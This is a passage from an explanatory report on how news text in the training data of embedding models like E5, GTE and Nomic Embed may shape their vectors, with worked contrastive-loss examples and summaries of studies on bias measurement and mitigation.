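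All three figures are minimums because they count only collections the developers labelled as news. The 69 million pairs from web pages in E5 and the 147 million in GTE must each include some from news sites. Multilingual E5 also has a small miscellaneous category with news datasets from CNN, the Daily Mail and the American broadcaster NPR.

A source's share of the pairs can also differ from its share of the training. GTE's developers gave each source a probability proportional to the square root of its size:

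$$p_i=\frac{\sqrt{n_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{n_j}}$$

The rule favours small sources. If each of the nine categories in their data table counts as one source, news supplies 2.4 per cent of the training examples, six times its share of the pairs. The model would then train on each news pair six or seven times on average, but on only about 60 per cent of the social media pairs. This is a rough estimate, because the true figures depend on the sizes of the 33 separate datasets.

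Nomic Embed v2 is more open than any of these. Nussbaum and Duderstadt compared nine multilingual models and found that theirs was the only one with public pretraining data. They count multilingual E5 as closed, since its sources are listed in a table but the data isn't public. They trained on 1.6 billion pairs. The multilingual part came from mC4, a large web crawl, and multilingual CC News, the same two collections that supplied about a third of the pairs for multilingual E5. Because the pairs are public, other researchers could count the news pairs, or change the headlines and retrain the model.

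Newer models are not always more open. The training mixture of *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) includes datasets that its developers can't disclose under their contracts. The two training stages are also becoming less distinct. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) already used text pairs while training a language model of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch.

### What a headline does to an article's vector

In contrastive training, the model has to pick out the right article for each headline. It gets a batch of pairs, and for each headline the articles from all the other pairs serve as wrong answers. The loss for one headline is

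$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h,a)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,a)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(h,a_j)/\tau}}$$

where $h$ is the headline's vector, $a$ is the vector of its own article and the $a_j$ are the vectors of the other articles. The temperature $\tau$, which is 0.01 in E5 and GTE, determines how much a small difference in cosine matters. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right article.

Suppose a batch has only three articles, and the headline is "Twelve die in stampede at Norland stadium".

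| Article | Cosine with headline | Cosine divided by 0.01 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Norland stadium accident | 0.80 | 80 | 88% |
| A similar accident at a concert | 0.78 | 78 | 12% |
| Norland's budget | 0.50 | 50 | Almost 0 |

The loss is −log(0.88), or about 0.13. To reduce it, training pulls the headline and its own article together and pushes the headline away from the concert article. The budget article is already so far away that it has practically no effect. E5's real batches had 32,768 pairs, so they were more likely to include other articles similar to the headline's own.

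This objective has much the same target as word2vec. If the wrong answers are a random sample of the collection, the best possible cosines satisfy

$$\frac{\cos(h,a)}{\tau}=\log\frac{P(a\mid h)}{P(a)}+C_h$$

where $C_h$ is a constant for each headline. The fraction compares how probable the article is under this headline with how probable it is overall, so its logarithm is the PMI of the two. Real vectors can only approximate this, as with skip-gram.

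Suppose 5 per cent of all news articles are about crashes, but 40 per cent of those with "horror" in the headline are. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm is 2.1. Multiplying that logarithm by the temperature shows that crash articles have a cosine with "horror" headlines only about 0.02 higher than articles on a subject where the word is as common as average. As with crisis language in static embeddings, sensational wording creates an association at this stage only if newspapers use it more for some subjects than for others.

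How developers build batches reinforces this. In GTE and Nomic Embed v2, all the pairs in a batch come from the same kind of source, so when the model matches a headline to its article, the wrong answers are all other news articles. An alarming tone that all news shares doesn't help it find the right one. The model could still learn that tone in pretraining, or from the web pages.

Most of these pairs also include only the opening of the article, because E5 and GTE cut every text to 128 tokens, usually fewer than 100 English words, during contrastive pretraining. Reporters tend to put the main facts of a story in the opening, so the training pairs the headline with the part of the article that most resembles it.

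### Could sensational headlines shift the vectors?

Headlines and articles can differ in tone, as Feliciani and colleagues found in press reports on crowd accidents. If a newspaper uses "stampede" in the headline of a sober account of people who fell and suffocated, training draws the vectors of the headline and the article together. Someone who searches for "stampede" will then find the article, as the developers intend, but the article may also end up closer to alarming texts.

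The opposite could happen too, because the same network produces both vectors and training moves them towards each other. If "horror" often appears above mild stories in the training text, the model could come to represent it as a mild word. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

Filtering probably removes some of the vaguest headlines. E5's developers trained a first model on 1.3 billion pairs, then kept a pair only if that model ranked the article among the two best matches for its headline against a million random passages. "You won't believe what happened next" would fit thousands of articles, so most pairs with such headlines would fail. "Horror as stampede kills 12 at Norland stadium" is as specific as a sober headline and would pass. Nussbaum and Duderstadt used a small multilingual E5 model for a similar filter, so that model's rankings influenced which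 texts their own model learned to match. GTE's developers did no such filtering.

None of these papers tests whether sensational headlines shift the vectors. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same articles, one with alarming headlines and one with plain headlines that report the same facts. The headlines could come from a language model or from the Upworthy experiments, where editors wrote several for each story. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) used a Llama model to rewrite each of 20,000 headlines from 18 news sites twice, producing one version that kept the content and one that kept the style. It used these versions to learn how to split a headline's embedding into content and style parts. The study worked with finished embeddings, but the same kind of rewriting could supply headlines for training.

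The experiment would need a manageable amount of computing time, since pretraining the smallest E5 model took one day on 16 graphics processors. But news makes up only about 1 per cent of E5's pairs, so even a real effect might be too small to detect. Multilingual E5's mixture, which is 16 per cent news, would give a better chance of detecting one. After training, the experimenters could measure whether neutral descriptions of accidents, diseases or countries were closer to alarming sentences in one model than in the other.

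### Retraining language models on different text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training copies of existing language models on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text. Some copies got news articles and others got Reddit posts. The researchers then asked each copy to respond to political statements and trained it to detect hate speech and misinformation.

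The copies' political leanings generally shifted towards those of their new text. Left-leaning copies were better at recognising hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning ones at recognising it against groups such as white people and men. When detecting misinformation, the copies tended to be stricter with sources from the other political side. As with the headline classifiers built on the two Chinese encyclopedias, the training text affected which mistakes a system made. Left- and right-leaning outlets differ in both the stories they choose and the words they use, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

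Training a model from scratch lets researchers control all of its training text. Trhlik and colleagues added gender-swapped sentences to the training text of small BERT-like models and changed it in several other ways. They used the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good language models on about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. The corpus contains 100 million words of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia.

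They first compared this corpus with a reconstruction of BERT's training text, made up of Wikipedia and books:

| | BabyLM corpus | Reconstructed BERT corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 million words | about 3 billion tokens |
| US school grade needed to read it | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Words for men | 2.07% | 1.83% |
| Words for women | 1.03% | 1.30% |
| Words for Black people | 0.035% | 0.062% |
| Words for Muslims | 0.007% | 0.028% |
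| Toxic sentences | 3.12% | 0.95% |
| Hate speech sentences | 0.55% | 0.34% |

The supposedly child-friendly corpus had three times the rate of toxic sentences. The researchers checked 200 of the sentences the classifiers had flagged, and the vast majority contained slurs or very aggressive language.

The emotion measure counts words that a dictionary links to joy, sadness, fear, surprise, anger or disgust. The BabyLM corpus was slightly more emotional overall than the BERT corpus, mainly because of joy and surprise. A sentiment classifier labelled fewer of its sentences neutral. Sentences that mentioned social groups were mostly more negative in BabyLM, except those that mentioned Muslims. Neither corpus is news, and the two differ greatly in size and difficulty, so the comparison can't show how emotional text affects a model. It does show that a simple description of a corpus, such as "for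 children", is a poor guide to its contents.

### When models pick up bias, and what reduces it

Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with two benchmarks that pair sentences that fit a stereotype with matching sentences that contradict it. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so a model with no preference scores 50. The researchers averaged the two scores and compared the result with the model's average score on three tests of grammar and general knowledge.

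Models that did better on the language tests also showed more bias, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLM models and 0.75 among 16 standard ones. This may partly reflect a limit of the benchmarks. A model that has hardly learned English will choose almost at random and get a bias score near 50, so a low score can result from poor English as well as from a lack of bias. The same problem arose with the vectors trained on tweets, which had weak associations even for flowers and weapons.

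During training, bias appeared early and then levelled off, while language ability kept improving more gradually. Trhlik and colleagues think the early rise comes from topic imbalances and stereotypes in the text. If they are right, a developer who waits until training is finished to deal with bias misses the period when most of it forms.

The next table shows how other changes to the training text affected bias and performance. The gender-swapped copies from the earlier experiment are the comparison in the last row.

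| Change to the training text | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrote toxic sentences and kept their meaning | Fell a little | Rose slightly |
| Researchers deleted all toxic sentences | Fell significantly | Fell slightly |
| Researchers deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences | Fell less than after deleting toxic ones | Fell slightly |
| A language model randomly swapped references to race and gender | Fell more than with gender-swapped copies | Rose slightly |

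Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.39 per cent of the corpus. Deleting them reduced bias more than deleting an equal number of harmless sentences, while performance fell by about the same amount in both cases, so the toxic content itself must have mattered. Deleting harmless sentences served as a control, as did the random removals from the *New York Times* archive.

The more interesting result for news is that rewriting sentences reduced the bias much less than deleting them. Rewriting changes the wording but keeps what a sentence reports, while deleting removes both. If toxic wording had caused most of the bias, the two should have worked about equally well. The gap suggests that the content of the sentences mattered more, which would make selection the larger problem in this corpus. Trhlik and colleagues offer another explanation, that the rewriting model introduced its own style and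 biases. Rewrites by people, or by several different models, would help to decide between the two explanations.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to crisis reporting. A sober report of a massacre is very negative but not toxic, so a filter for slurs and insults would leave it in. To test the effect of crisis language, researchers would have to delete or rewrite reports of violence and disasters, with a control that removes the same amount of other news.

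Trhlik and colleagues also tried to reduce bias in BERT and two BabyLM models without changing the original training text. Some methods edit only the finished vectors. Sent-Debias, for example, finds the directions in which sentence vectors differ by gender and subtracts them, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues used a direction from "he" to "she". It lowered the bias score in all three models. A related method, INLP, trains a classifier to predict a person's gender or race from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this until little of that information can be found. INLP reduced gender bias, but for race it did not reduce the overall score and made the models less accurate.

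Other methods train the model further. Continued training on balanced Wikipedia text reduced bias, with some loss of accuracy. Training the model directly to avoid gender stereotypes when it interprets pronouns reduced both bias and accuracy the most.

The BabyLM model that took less compute to train responded to all these methods in nearly the same way as BERT, with a correlation of 0.98 between their combined changes in bias and performance. This is good evidence that small models can help researchers choose what to try on larger ones. But all the scores come from two English benchmarks. Trhlik and colleagues also note earlier findings that editing vectors after training can hide a bias from simple tests without removing it.

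### Do vector tests predict harm in applications?

A bias score matters to users only if it is related to how a system will treat them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) tested whether this is true of WEAT scores. They used two embedding algorithms to make English and Spanish word embeddings with different amounts of bias. They measured each embedding with WEAT and used it to build two kinds of application. In most cases, the WEAT scores did not correlate with the bias of the applications, and the researchers recommended measuring bias in the application itself.

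In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) doubted that this comparison was fair, because the vector tests and the application tests often measured different biases. For example, the WEAT on maths and arts was used to predict the result of an application test about occupations, although a set of vectors could easily have one stereotype and not the other.

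The occupation test, WinoBias, uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A program has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. The pronoun fits the stereotype for the occupation in half of the sentences and goes against it in the rest. The bias score is the difference in performance between the two halves. For example, a program that got 80 per cent right with stereotyped pronouns and 65 per cent with the others would have a bias score of 15 points.

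The second application was a program that detects hate speech in tweets. Here the score is the difference in performance between tweets about men and tweets about women. Katô and Miyao added a comparison between tweets that sound like white English and tweets that sound like African-American English. Such programs often mistake African-American English for hate speech, which can lead a platform to remove harmless posts by Black users.

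To make the vector tests measure the same biases, Katô and Miyao took the test words from the application data:

1. For occupations, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, with "he", "him", "she" and "her".
2. For hate speech, they calculated the PMI between each word and each label, such as "hate speech" or "about women".
3. They listed the 40 words with the highest PMI for each label, leaving out words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets, and picked suitable words from the list by hand.
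4. They trained skip-gram and fastText vectors, on Wikipedia for the pronoun task and on tweets for hate speech, and adjusted them to produce 45 sets with different amounts of bias.
5. They scored every set with WEAT and the classifier-based RNSB, and compared the results with the applications built on the same vectors.

The vector scores now had moderate to high correlations with some application scores, but little or no correlation with others. Mismatched words therefore explain only part of the earlier failure. A developer can't assume that vectors with a low WEAT score will produce a fair program, even if the words suit the task.

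The experiment also provides little evidence about differences between kinds of text. The 45 sets varied because the researchers had deliberately made them more or less biased, and none came from news. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the natural differences between a newspaper and an encyclopedia would carry over to an application as predictably.

One reason for a weak link is that an application learns from its own labelled examples after it receives the vectors. A hate speech detector can learn to ignore an association that doesn't help it, or pick up a new one from biased labels. Search engines built on text-embedding models may not have this training step. They calculate a vector for every document in advance, compare each one with the query's vector, and show the documents with the closest vectors first. An unwanted association can then change the ranking directly.

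Suppose a recruiter's software ranks 5,000 résumés by their cosine with a job advertisement and shows the top 100. One résumé ranks 95th, with a cosine of 0.842. Changing only the name at the top lowers its cosine to 0.839 and its rank to 130th, so a difference of 0.003 keeps the recruiter from seeing the candidate. Training at a temperature of 0.01 also gives weight to small differences in cosine, so testers should look at changes in rank as well as in the cosine.

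Repeating the same swap of names over many résumés and job advertisements would show whether a text-embedding model treats groups differently, but not whether news text was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the model with its news pairs replaced by the same number of pairs from other sources, then repeat the name swaps. If the difference remained, it would have to come from other pairs, from the language model's pretraining, or from the labelled examples used at the end of training.
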